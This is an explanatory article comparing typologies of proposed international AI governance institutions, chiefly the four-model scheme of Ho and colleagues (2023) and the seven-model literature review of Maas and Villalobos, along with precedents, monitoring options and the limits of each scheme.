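# Typologies of institutional models for international AI governance

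## What is a typology of international AI institutions?

International AI governance means making and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence above the level of a single state. Companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, people almost everywhere use them, and an accident or misuse in one country can harm people in others. Scholars, companies and governments have therefore proposed many new international bodies for AI, such as a scientific panel, an inspectorate or a shared laboratory. Many of these proposals have similar names but quite different contents.

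A typology of international AI institutions sorts them into kinds by stated criteria so that they can be compared. *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012), a political science methods article, lists several uses for typologies, including forming concepts, identifying the dimensions along which cases differ, and sorting cases. The best-known typologies of AI institutions sort by function, meaning the job an institution would do. Others sort by how centralized a body would be, whether its rules would legally bind states, or who could join.

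### Functions, models and institutions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) identify eight functions that the world might need for advanced AI, by which they mean highly capable, general-purpose systems. These functions include setting safety standards and monitoring compliance with them. They group the eight functions into four institutional models. Each model is an idealized kind of institution, defined by the functions it combines, and no real body has to match it exactly. Ho and colleagues add that one could divide the same functions among organizations in other ways, so their models are suggestions about which functions go well together.

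*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, contains the other much-used scheme of that year, which has seven models. It defines international institutions broadly, including formal organizations with a founding document, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), small treaty secretariats, such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and loose groupings of states, such as the G7. An "AI institution" could therefore be anything from a large agency with inspectors to little more than a regular meeting of ministers.

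A single institution often has several functions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, keeps a bank of reactor fuel, and sends missions to assess whether countries that want nuclear programmes are ready to regulate them. Maas and Villalobos therefore cite the agency as an example of more than one of their seven models.

Such bundles of functions have practical causes. One function can support another. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI could reward states for accepting international rules, which is some reason to give distribution and inspection to the same institution, though they assign them to separate ones. Mandates also grow. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it adopted a safeguards document only in 1961, took its leading role in non-proliferation after the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. Anyone who proposes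 to copy the IAEA therefore has to state which functions and which period they mean.

### The precedents that recur

Most proposals take an existing institution as their pattern. Six come up again and again:

- The IAEA, an autonomous organization within the United Nations system, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical standards for civil aviation and monitors whether states adopt them.
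- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) convenes scientists to assess climate research for governments, without prescribing policy.
- CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a joint laboratory in which states pool resources for particle physics.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews whether countries' rules meet them.
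- Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, is a public-private partnership that funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in low-income countries.

These bodies influence states in very different ways, which the list does not show. According to Ho and colleagues, ICAO's standards have force because states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Many states outside the FATF follow its standards because they see an advantage in doing so. The IPCC has no comparable way to get states to act, so its influence depends on the authority of its reports. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on some 14,000 papers.

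A precedent's name is therefore a poor guide to what a proposed AI body would do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of how scholars use the nuclear comparison, also lists several proposals for hybrids that combine functions from the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO.

### Regime complexes, soft law and framework conventions

Any new international AI institution would join many existing ones. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study of China's proposed AI organization, credits the term to Kal Raustiala and David Victor, who introduced it in 2004. Trade is the usual contrast because the WTO is its central institution. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*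 (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) finds no such institution for AI and describes the arrangements as strongly decentralized.

A later inventory by Johannes Geith and colleagues covered more than a hundred institutions. As Guey and colleagues summarize it, the AI regime complex is concentrated in Europe and only weakly differentiated by function. This is awkward for functional typologies, because if most existing institutions do the same few jobs, they will fall into one or two categories and leave the rest nearly empty.

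The instruments these bodies produce range from hard law, which binds states legally, as a treaty does, to soft law, which commits them only politically through recommendations, principles, declarations and codes of conduct. The 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, are both soft law. States often prefer soft law because it is easier to agree on and requires them to give up less sovereignty.

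A treaty classed as hard law may not yet bind anyone. Council of Europe (2026) describes its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, with 21 signatories by June 2026. But signature alone does not put a treaty into force, and the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force.

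That treaty is also a framework convention, a form that states have used mainly for the environment. *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009) explains that the convention sets out objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, and later agreements, usually protocols, supply detailed rules and targets. In the standard example, states first agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, then added more specific commitments in the Montreal Protocol. One proposal for AI in Maas and Villalobos' review is to start with a UN framework convention and introduce the first enforceable regulations in a later protocol.

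Framework conventions are attractive when states agree that a problem exists and disagree about the remedy. But Matz-Lück warns that they are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other treaties, because ordinary treaty law governs both the convention and its protocols.

### Five approaches, of which most typologies cover two

Founding a new institution is only one way to govern AI internationally. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches:

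1. Regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad. Export controls on AI chips work this way, as does the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape what companies do in other markets.
2. Apply existing international law and institutions to AI as they stand. Many international lawyers hold that humanitarian law, human rights law and the doctrine of state responsibility already cover it.
3. Adapt existing institutions or treaties, for instance by giving the G20 a coordinating committee for AI.
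4. Create new institutions on the pattern of past or existing ones, such as an IPCC for AI.
5. Create institutions of an entirely new kind. One example is "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators that compete for business.

Tallberg and colleagues make a similar division from a legal perspective. New rules can come from reinterpreting existing ones, adding to them, or creating a new framework. As an example of adding to existing rules, they cite the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, because states amended it in 2015 to cover automated vehicles. The boundaries between categories are not firm, though. Tallberg and colleagues treat the EU's AI Act as a new framework beyond the nation state, while in the five-part scheme the spread of EU rules abroad is an effect of unilateral regulation.

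The review by Maas and Villalobos mainly covers new institutions modelled on earlier ones and, to a lesser extent, institutions with novel designs. Most typologies of proposed institutions have about the same range. Maas and Villalobos focus on new institutions because these might respond better to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI, and because the political climate of 2023 seemed unusually favourable to founding one. They acknowledge that states have lately tended to extend existing norms or adapt existing bodies, and that the United States has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements. A government that uses a typology of new institutions is therefore choosing among options that states have recently been reluctant to adopt.

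Ho and colleagues present their models as roles that either existing or new institutions could fill, so their scheme is also relevant to adapting existing ones. Other scholars map existing initiatives instead of proposals. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) separates these mapping studies from the normative literature on what the institutions ought to be. The distinction matters because the two kinds of scheme often use the same vocabulary.

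### Why typologies multiplied in 2023

Scholars were already classifying AI governance initiatives before 2023. According to a Council of Europe inventory cited by Tallberg and colleagues, international organizations launched 166 such initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities launched 154. In 2023, calls for new institutions became more numerous and more ambitious. AI capabilities were advancing faster than most people had expected, and governments, international organizations and leading AI companies voiced support for some new international body. Maas and Villalobos counted forty-nine proposals in their review, some a decade old and many very recent.

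Much of the public argument relied on analogies, with some people wanting an IAEA for AI and others a CERN. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post that introduced the four-model paper, grants that analogies are a useful start but objects that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. Ho instead asks, in order, which benefits and risks need international management, which functions they require, and which organizations can best provide those functions. Functional typologies grew out of the second question. They let people who disagreed about the right precedent still discuss the same list of functions.

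### Five tests

A neat typology can still mislead, so it helps to ask five questions about it: what kind of thing it classifies, whether its categories overlap, whether they cover every case, whether two people would classify the same case the same way, and whether it helps anyone choose an institutional model.

A typology of international AI institutions may classify proposals, functions or existing bodies, and typologies that classify different things are not simply alternatives to one another. Maas and Villalobos sort proposals, while Ho and colleagues start from functions and build institutions from them. Guey and colleagues code fifteen existing or announced bodies and instruments, including summit declarations, standing organizations and the EU's AI Act, which is a statute. They acknowledge that this mix causes difficulty when they score how formalized each case is, because the AI Act's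 score reflects the apparatus that implements the law, whereas an organization's score reflects its own charter and secretariat.

Overlap between kinds is a defect if the purpose is to count cases or to give each a single place. Sometimes adding a second dimension removes the overlap. In a classic example, the economist Albert Hirschman's "exit, voice and loyalty", the categories overlap because a member can protest and leave, or protest and stay. Separating the choice of leaving or staying from the choice of speaking up or keeping quiet solves this. A second dimension can also help classify a body with several functions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of collectively governed AI projects, crosses five kinds of pooled resource with eight governance functions and lets each institution occupy a region of the grid instead of one cell. The drawback is that an institution's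 kind can no longer be given in one word.

How much a typology should cover depends on its purpose. Ho and colleagues call their list of functions non-exhaustive. Maas and Villalobos leave out courts, military alliances and several other types of institution because people rarely proposed them for AI. That rule is fair for a literature review, but it would be a poor one for a government asking what kinds of institution are possible, since the typology would have no category for an idea that nobody had yet published.

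Authors skip testing for agreement between coders more often than any other test. Guey and colleagues go further than most, with published data and some rules that a stranger could apply. For example, a case earns one point each for having a budget, a secretariat, a public charter, voting rules and a defined membership. Their membership variable is less reliable. The method lists four options for entry (shared values, capability, region, or open to all), but the results table assigns a fifth, "club", to three cases: the BRICS statement and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A second coder using only the four listed options would have had to classify those three cases differently.

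The hardest test for a typology is whether it helps anyone choose. Collier and colleagues defend typologies against critics who regard them as unsophisticated, or as useful only while researchers are still collecting data. They think the real issue is whether the distinctions serve the researcher's goals. For AI institutions the goal is often practical, because someone has to decide what to build, join or pay for, and sorting alone does not settle that. Maas and Villalobos did not always assess how effective their models would be, and they found most proposals vague about the specific attributes an institution would need. A reader can easily classify a proposed agency under "enforcement" when its author has not said who could vote in it or what its inspectors could examine, but a state deciding whether to join would need to know both.

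## How does the four-model scheme of 2023 work?

The scheme that Ho and colleagues published in July 2023 starts with problems and then identifies institutions to address them. The eleven authors came from universities and the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### From challenges to functions

They start from two challenges, promoting AI's benefits around the world and managing the risks that countries share. Each challenge leads to two objectives.

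The objectives concerning AI's benefits are to spread beneficial technology and to harmonize regulation. Many societies lack the computing power, internet service or trained people to use advanced AI. Where national rules differ, developers may refuse to export to countries whose rules they find unsuitable, because compliance costs money and they fear misuse or the theft of their designs.

For risks, the objectives are to ensure safe development and use and to manage "geopolitical risk factors". The first covers misuse and accidents. AI could already help invent dangerous chemicals in 2023, and since people can use an AI product from almost anywhere, a state cannot protect itself by regulating only its own companies. The second covers rivalry between states. A state gains so much from being ahead in AI that it may regulate its companies too lightly or break a promise to regulate them. States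 that want safe AI but do not know how to achieve it need advice and standards, while states that are tempted to cheat, or fear that their rivals will, need someone to verify compliance.

Ho and colleagues derive eight functions from these objectives and sort them into two families. They call one family "science and technology research, development and diffusion":

- **Conduct or support AI safety research:** study how AI systems fail or become dangerous, and how to prevent it.
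- **Build consensus on opportunities and risks:** improve international understanding of what AI may bring and how to reduce the dangers.
- **Develop frontier AI:** build cutting-edge systems.
- **Distribute and enable access to AI:** supply such systems, along with the education, infrastructure and local business support that people need to use them.

The other family is "international rulemaking and enforcement", although none of its functions is punishing a state that breaks the rules:

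- **Set safety norms and standards:** lay down how developers may build and release AI and how states should regulate it.
- **Support implementation of standards:** help countries put them into practice.
- **Monitor compliance:** carry out audits or evaluations, and issue certificates or licences.
- **Control inputs:** manage or monitor the ingredients of potentially dangerous AI, such as computing power, data and the models themselves.

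### Reading the table

Ho and colleagues then mark whether each function serves each objective. The table below shows their entries, with the functions as rows. The last column lists the body that would perform each function.

| Function | Spread beneficial technology | Harmonize regulation | Ensure safe development and use | Manage geopolitical risk factors | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
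| Safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Agency |
| Support implementation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Agency |
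| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Agency |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Agency |

Of the 32 cells in the table, 9 are "yes", 8 are "maybe" and 15 are "no". The table marks monitoring compliance and controlling inputs "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk factors, so the case for inspectors depends mainly on rivalry between states. For a government more worried about accidents and careless companies, the table marks building consensus, setting standards and helping countries apply them "yes", but inspection only "maybe".

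Rivalry also makes inspection hard to agree on. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. But they think major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, and that a regime for smaller rivalries may be feasible.

Some entries are open to doubt. Monitoring gets a "no" under harmonizing regulation, yet two of the precedents that Ho and colleagues cite for harmonization, ICAO and the FATF, also audit states, and a country that has to show good rules to get access to AI has some reason to exaggerate them. The table also treats indirect effects unevenly. Sharing access gets a "maybe" under geopolitical risk because it might reward states for joining an agreement, but building consensus gets a "no", although the paper warns that states will be hard to enlist if they disagree about the risks.

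Safety research has no "yes", so the AI Safety Project is supported by a single "maybe". Ho and colleagues see value in the research but are unsure whether an international effort would speed it up or spread its results more widely. The "maybe" for controlling inputs, under safe development, partly reflects timing. They would consider such controls in the longer term, if cheaper hardware and better algorithms meant that many people could build dangerous systems. Readers need the paper's text to distinguish these two kinds of doubt, since both are marked "maybe".

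Another row of the original table lists international efforts that existed in mid-2023, and it has entries for only three functions. The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union were doing some consensus-building. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission had started work on standards. The entry for control of inputs is the semiconductor export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to keep certain chips and chip-making equipment from China, with no international institution in charge.

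### A commission to build consensus

The only function of the Commission on Frontier AI would be to convene experts to assess questions such as how regulation affects innovation and which AI capabilities could have military or criminal uses. Governments would set it up on the model of the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, and the scientific panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. Ho and colleagues argue that governments may have to act on some risks before any harm has occurred, which is difficult without a widely accepted account of where AI is heading.

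The IPCC can draw on a large, mature science. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023, so a Commission would have had much less to assess, and Ho and colleagues suggest that it might need to stimulate research by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. A thin literature also makes it harder to limit political influence. If governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there is no established discipline to keep the interests of their states from shaping the experts' judgments. The IPCC lets governments review its key documents line by line, but accepts only changes that are consistent with the underlying scientific report. This safeguard is weaker when the report leaves many questions open.

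Ho and colleagues would like the working groups to consist mainly of scientists and the main decision-making bodies to represent all regions. They concede that broad representation may make meaningful consensus harder to reach. They think the aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a Commission, especially a politically broad one, may fail to achieve it, and that less formal advisory panels might keep up with the technology better. The United Nations has since chosen the formal approach, with a 2025 resolution, cited by Guey and colleagues, on an independent international scientific panel on AI.

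### An organization to set rules

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It could be purely intergovernmental or include companies and civil society groups. Its main precedents are ICAO, the FATF and the IAEA.

Setting international standards is slow, and AI changes quickly. Ho adds that governments have limited capacity on frontier AI. The Organization might therefore work with faster expert bodies and, for urgent risks, begin with a small group of leading or like-minded states. A small group can decide more easily, but it may have more trouble bringing in the countries it left out.

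The Organization would also have to decide which systems to cover. Ho and colleagues want it to focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks and to leave alone the everyday AI that billions of people use. But the boundary keeps moving, and they noted in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

Some states might join because they agree about the risks or want money and technical help, and others to keep their access to AI technology, computing power or export markets. States are harder to persuade when an agreement limits what they develop themselves, since each may fear that others will cheat in secret or that inspectors will pass its secrets to an adversary. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification were fraught for the Chemical Weapons Convention and unsuccessful for the Biological Weapons Convention.

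"International Institutions for Advanced AI" concludes that such an organization may be valuable if the risks are global and countries cannot protect themselves with their own technical measures. Its effectiveness would depend on its membership and decision-making. The paper leaves open what arrangement would be legitimate and effective while also attracting the states that matter.

### Grades of monitoring

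Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. In the mildest form that Ho and colleagues describe, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. For AI, this might mean registering large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. A more intrusive approach is for an international body to check whether a state has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would locate and visit large data centres, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. States may find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

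Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out the checking of jurisdictions in detail, and three of them, including Ho, also wrote the four-model paper. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. States would refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. In one version, a state would have to license three things to earn its certificate:

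- models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations;
- the companies that train models above a set size;
- data centres above a set capacity, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

Aviation, shipping and finance already work roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. The International Maritime Organization audits states too, and foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force also uses eleven defined outcomes to judge whether a state's rules work in practice.

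Ho and colleagues write loosely of states closing their airspace to jurisdictions without "ICAO-certification". ICAO sets standards for licences but doesn't issue them, and national regulators enforce its standards. For instance, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, runs the *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, which assesses whether a country can meet ICAO standards but does not assess each of its airlines. If the country falls short, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

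This arrangement helps protect commercial secrets. Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading AI companies to oversee those companies themselves, while smaller states could ask the international body to do it for them. The weak point is that a government would be checking companies it wants to win the race. Certification would include a judgment of whether a state can reliably enforce its rules, but a state that can enforce them may not want to. Checks on jurisdictions therefore seem better suited to states that intend to comply than to rival states, the case in which monitoring is given a firm "yes". The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

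The precedents provide better evidence on whether countries adopt standards than on whether those standards work. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledge that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess.

Inspecting data centres raises technical problems as well as political ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task into confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and establishing that nobody is hiding undeclared uses. The paper describes six layers of checks for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on external devices that intercept data passing between chips or measure things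 such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

States would need fairly little preparation to begin on the layers that rely on people, but it is unclear how well these layers would work against a government whose staff are loyal or good at lying. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the hardware layers until substantial further research is done.

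*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises the four-model paper, along with several other proposals, for depending on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist "at governance grade", such as devices on a chip that meter its computation. The criticism is fair for data-centre inspection and some kinds of input control, but it does not apply to most of the scheme. A scientific commission needs no such devices, and states can already report on themselves or audit one another's laws.

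### Who would control inputs?

The table and the prose differ on control of inputs. In the table, Ho and colleagues assign it, along with the other three rulemaking functions, to an "Advanced AI Governance Agency". In the prose, they call the body an "Organization" and describe its work as standards, implementation and monitoring. They mention computing power there only to say that states might make access to it conditional on joining, and that large projects may be easier to detect because advanced AI needs so much of it.

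The gap matters because their definition of control includes both managing inputs and merely monitoring them. It would cover an agency that keeps a register of advanced chips and an agency that decides who may buy them, yet a state gives up far less power by accepting a register. Trager and colleagues separate these jobs by having states run the export controls, while the organization they propose could optionally track the location and ownership of AI chips.

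Input control may also get harder just as it becomes more necessary. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $100,000 six years later. Many more people could then build a dangerous system, which is when Ho and colleagues would consider controlling inputs. But the training run would also be far smaller and therefore much easier to hide.

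### A partnership to share access

The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them. Because frontier systems are expensive to build, Ho and colleagues picture a public-private partnership that pools money from member states and development programmes. It would also work with AI companies, for example by buying access to their models.

Its precedents include two global health partnerships, Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They also include two examples of an international body holding a powerful technology, the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority was proposed in the years after the Second World War, but states never created it.

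The mix reflects two purposes. One is to help people whom the market serves badly. Companies may not build systems that work in these people's languages or locations, may charge too much, and may restrict deep access to their models for fear of imitation, which stops others from adapting them. The other, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to make the world more stable. Access could reward states for accepting rules. If a neutral coalition had capable systems of its own, states might be less alarmed about falling behind in an AI race. Experts could also use those systems to study new threats early or repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

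These purposes are hard to combine. Helping underserved societies requires sharing AI widely, but a system that can protect against dangerous AI is likely to be dangerous in the wrong hands. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that accept a governance regime. Some of the people it was meant to help could live in the excluded states.

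Even where sharing is safe, lack of access may not be the main obstacle. People also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology, all of which cost a lot. Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread benefits but question whether it would do more good than other development programmes. They say it is unclear whether the Collaborative would be viable as a place to hold powerful AI under legitimate control.

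### A laboratory for safety research

The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them engineers, computing power and access to advanced models. Its precedents are CERN and ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Ho and colleagues argue that safety research may be underfunded because it is a public good, and that a shared project could correct this. They expect the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society groups to take the lead. Membership would widen later so that developers around the world recognize and use the results. CERN and ITER are intergovernmental, but the Safety Project would not have to be.

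The Safety Project would depend on models that belong to companies, whereas CERN runs its own accelerators. A company may not want outsiders to see a system that they could copy or learn to rebuild. This problem is partly solved because much of the research can be done without full access. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous capabilities through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. To study a model's internal workings, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

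A successful Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can study new systems during development and advise the colleagues building them. Ho and colleagues suggest addressing this with dual appointments. They leave open whether the Project would be the most effective way to make progress on safety, and Ho calls for careful thought about which research suits collaboration and which suits individual companies.

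### How well does the scheme classify and guide?

According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, the dimensions of a useful taxonomy need a sound conceptual basis. The four-model scheme has one, because a reader can trace each function back to a problem. Ho and colleagues do not claim that the scheme is complete or that their grouping is the most promising one.

The boundaries between the models are weak. Ho and colleagues call the Commission and the Safety Project an "obvious pairing", since either could expand into the other's work. They add that the Collaborative would probably do safety research and could become a world-leading Safety Project. If all these mergers happened, only one scientific body and one rulemaking body would remain, one for each of the two families of functions. The division between those families is firmer, and *International AI Institutions* also lists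 the Commission and the Governance Organization under different models.

Two people would probably agree more often on which functions a proposal includes than on which model it fits. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would set standards, assist states and certify compliance, all of which are functions of the Governance Organization. But they also want either the International AI Organization or a separate body to share safe AI technology, which is the Collaborative's function. The scheme has no rule for how much of a second function a body can take on before it counts as a different model or a hybrid. Ho and colleagues also give no rule for scoring the table, so another team could reasonably change several of its "maybes" to "yes" or "no".

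The scheme is most helpful at the start of choosing an institution. A government that can name its main worry can find the functions that address it, and then a possible body with its known difficulties. Comparing the bodies is much harder because each verdict depends on different conditions and the paper does not estimate costs or chances of success. In a summary published six weeks later, Ho listed remaining work, including finding out which models fit present needs and existing efforts, how to design them in practice, and whether anyone can overcome the difficulties.

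## How does the seven-model literature review sort proposals?

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sort other people's proposals, whereas Ho and colleagues derive institutions from problems. The Maas and Villalobos scheme is therefore a better guide to what people were asking for in 2023 than to what the world needs. Some later authors use it only as a catalogue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, refers readers to it for proposed institutions and concentrates on other questions, such as risk thresholds and types of agreement.

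### What the review covers

Each of the seven models is a cluster of institutions with one main function and usually several subsidiary ones. For each model, Maas and Villalobos record its functions, the forms it can take, the precedents that writers on AI commonly cite, those they have underexplored, proposals for AI bodies of that kind, and critiques.

The underexplored precedents are the most original part of the review. Someone looking for a body that tracks dangerous goods will soon find the IAEA, but probably not the CITES secretariat, which has a database of states' import and export reports under the treaty on trade in endangered species. For soft standards, Maas and Villalobos suggest the Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose food standards are unenforceable but internationally recognized. They mention these bodies only briefly and do not work out how the bodies' methods would apply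 to AI. The longer list is still useful, because states tend to model new organizations on ones they know. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a conference talk (Maas 2024), cites research by Reinsberg and Westerwinter on why states do this. Copying reduces uncertainty and makes an organization cheaper to set up.

Maas and Villalobos meant to exclude most plans for adapting existing institutions, as well as treaties that create no organization. They don't describe in the main text how they searched for proposals, so it is hard to judge which ones they may have missed.

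The table below summarizes the seven models. Its last column gives the number of proposals the text describes under each one, and the counting rules come after the models.

| Model | Main function | Common precedents | AI proposals described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what scientists agree on and inform policymakers | IPCC, IPBES | 5 |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response | OECD, G7, G20 | 6 |
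| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national policies, standards or norms | WTO, ICAO, FATF | 6 |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology | IAEA, Nuclear Suppliers Group | 19 |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Protect social stability and peace from a new technology or an emergency | Financial Stability Board | 2 |
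| International joint research | Pursue a common goal through a shared project | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | 11 |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Provide a technology or its benefits to those who lack them | Gavi, the Global Fund | 5 |

### Scientific consensus-building

An institution of this kind establishes what scientists agree on and tells policymakers and the public, so that states share an understanding of the problem. It leaves policy choices to governments. In 2018, France and Canada proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, but the initiative became the Global Partnership on AI. Maas and Villalobos report that Kemp and others wanted such a panel to track and forecast progress in AI, with a structural assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues.

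Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, propose a more active body. Their Observatory would:

- keep a global database of AI incidents, with standard reports on matters such as a system's purpose, training and evaluation;
- keep a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, and ideally set rules for outside access to models;
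- collect basic facts about AI, such as how much is spent on it, where, and for what uses;
- run working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as labour markets, education and healthcare;
- offer governments policy options and model laws;
- publish an annual report with forecasts, mainly about technologies likely to be in use within two or three years.

The Observatory would work much faster than the IPCC, gather contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and perhaps reward whistleblowers. The Carnegie Council (2023), an ethics nonprofit, made it one of five components of a framework for AI governance. The Council suggested that an existing neutral organization could manage it, since creating a new global body would take time. The Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* adds that the Observatory would benefit from a treaty but could begin through soft law.

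The main criticism of this model, as of the Commission on Frontier AI, is that there is too little evidence to base a consensus on. Huw Roberts points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and others add that climate researchers have rich data, while researchers who study digital technologies often lack access to data. Maas and Villalobos think that, without decisive evidence, a panel might provoke disputes among AI researchers instead of settling them.

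The Observatory is a partial answer because it would gather missing facts before anyone tried to agree on what they mean. But companies and governments would have to hand those facts over. Mulgan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the important work is deliberately secret and that a new body would have trouble winning legitimacy. Although the Observatory is meant to stay out of politics, its first obstacle is political, because its proponents would have to persuade the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the EU and India, among others, as well as the major companies.

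### Political consensus-building and norm-setting

States can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Institutions in this model give them a place to debate and find compromises, and put some pressure on states that hold back. If formal negotiations stall, the institutions can publish informal standards in the meantime.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose an International AI Organisation that would host discussions and set standards. It would begin with little formality, use soft law to help national policymakers, and be based in a neutral country. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition that would promote democratic values, counter malign uses of technology by authoritarian governments, and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Maas and Villalobos put both in the same model because both would build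 political agreement. But this functional label does not distinguish a neutral forum for rivals from a coalition on one side of a rivalry, a difference a government would need to know about before joining.

The two proposals also illustrate the usual criticism, which is that both broad and narrow membership have drawbacks. A broad forum may agree only on the minimum that every member will accept, and a narrow one that leaves out China could split the regime. The Governance Organization described by Ho and colleagues would face the same trade-off.

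Critics also doubt that non-binding agreements change much. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) give some evidence for this in *Global AI governance*. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools. Broad principles can also hide disagreement. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet in the EU that principle leads to bans on facial recognition, while China permits technology that recognizes ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

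Maas and Villalobos reply that soft norms can still be effective. Their most hopeful precedent is the Lysøen Declaration of 1998, which Canada and Norway started and which grew into a network of eleven committed states and several NGOs. They credit the network with an outsized influence on later agreements, including the Kimberley Process against conflict diamonds. However, those states already wanted much the same thing, so the example is better evidence for small groups than for a global forum.

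Most people who want political consensus-building on AI would put the subject on the agenda of the G20 or another existing body. Because the review covers new institutions, its count of six proposals understates interest in this function.

### Coordination of policy and regulation

Institutions in this model align national policies, standards or norms. Maas and Villalobos define the model broadly to include bodies that regulate a technology in detail, help states carry out agreed policies, harmonize rules, or certify industries or jurisdictions. Some of these bodies also monitor and enforce compliance.

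This category includes the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, in which uncertified countries would lose access to markets. It also includes Chowdhury's proposed governance body for generative AI, which companies that make or use the technology would fund unconditionally, and which could order them to change a system or stop using it. Kemp and others propose a milder institution, a Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law, which would coordinate existing efforts and encourage treaties on neglected issues. The three would affect an AI company very differently, since only Chowdhury's body could shut its product down.

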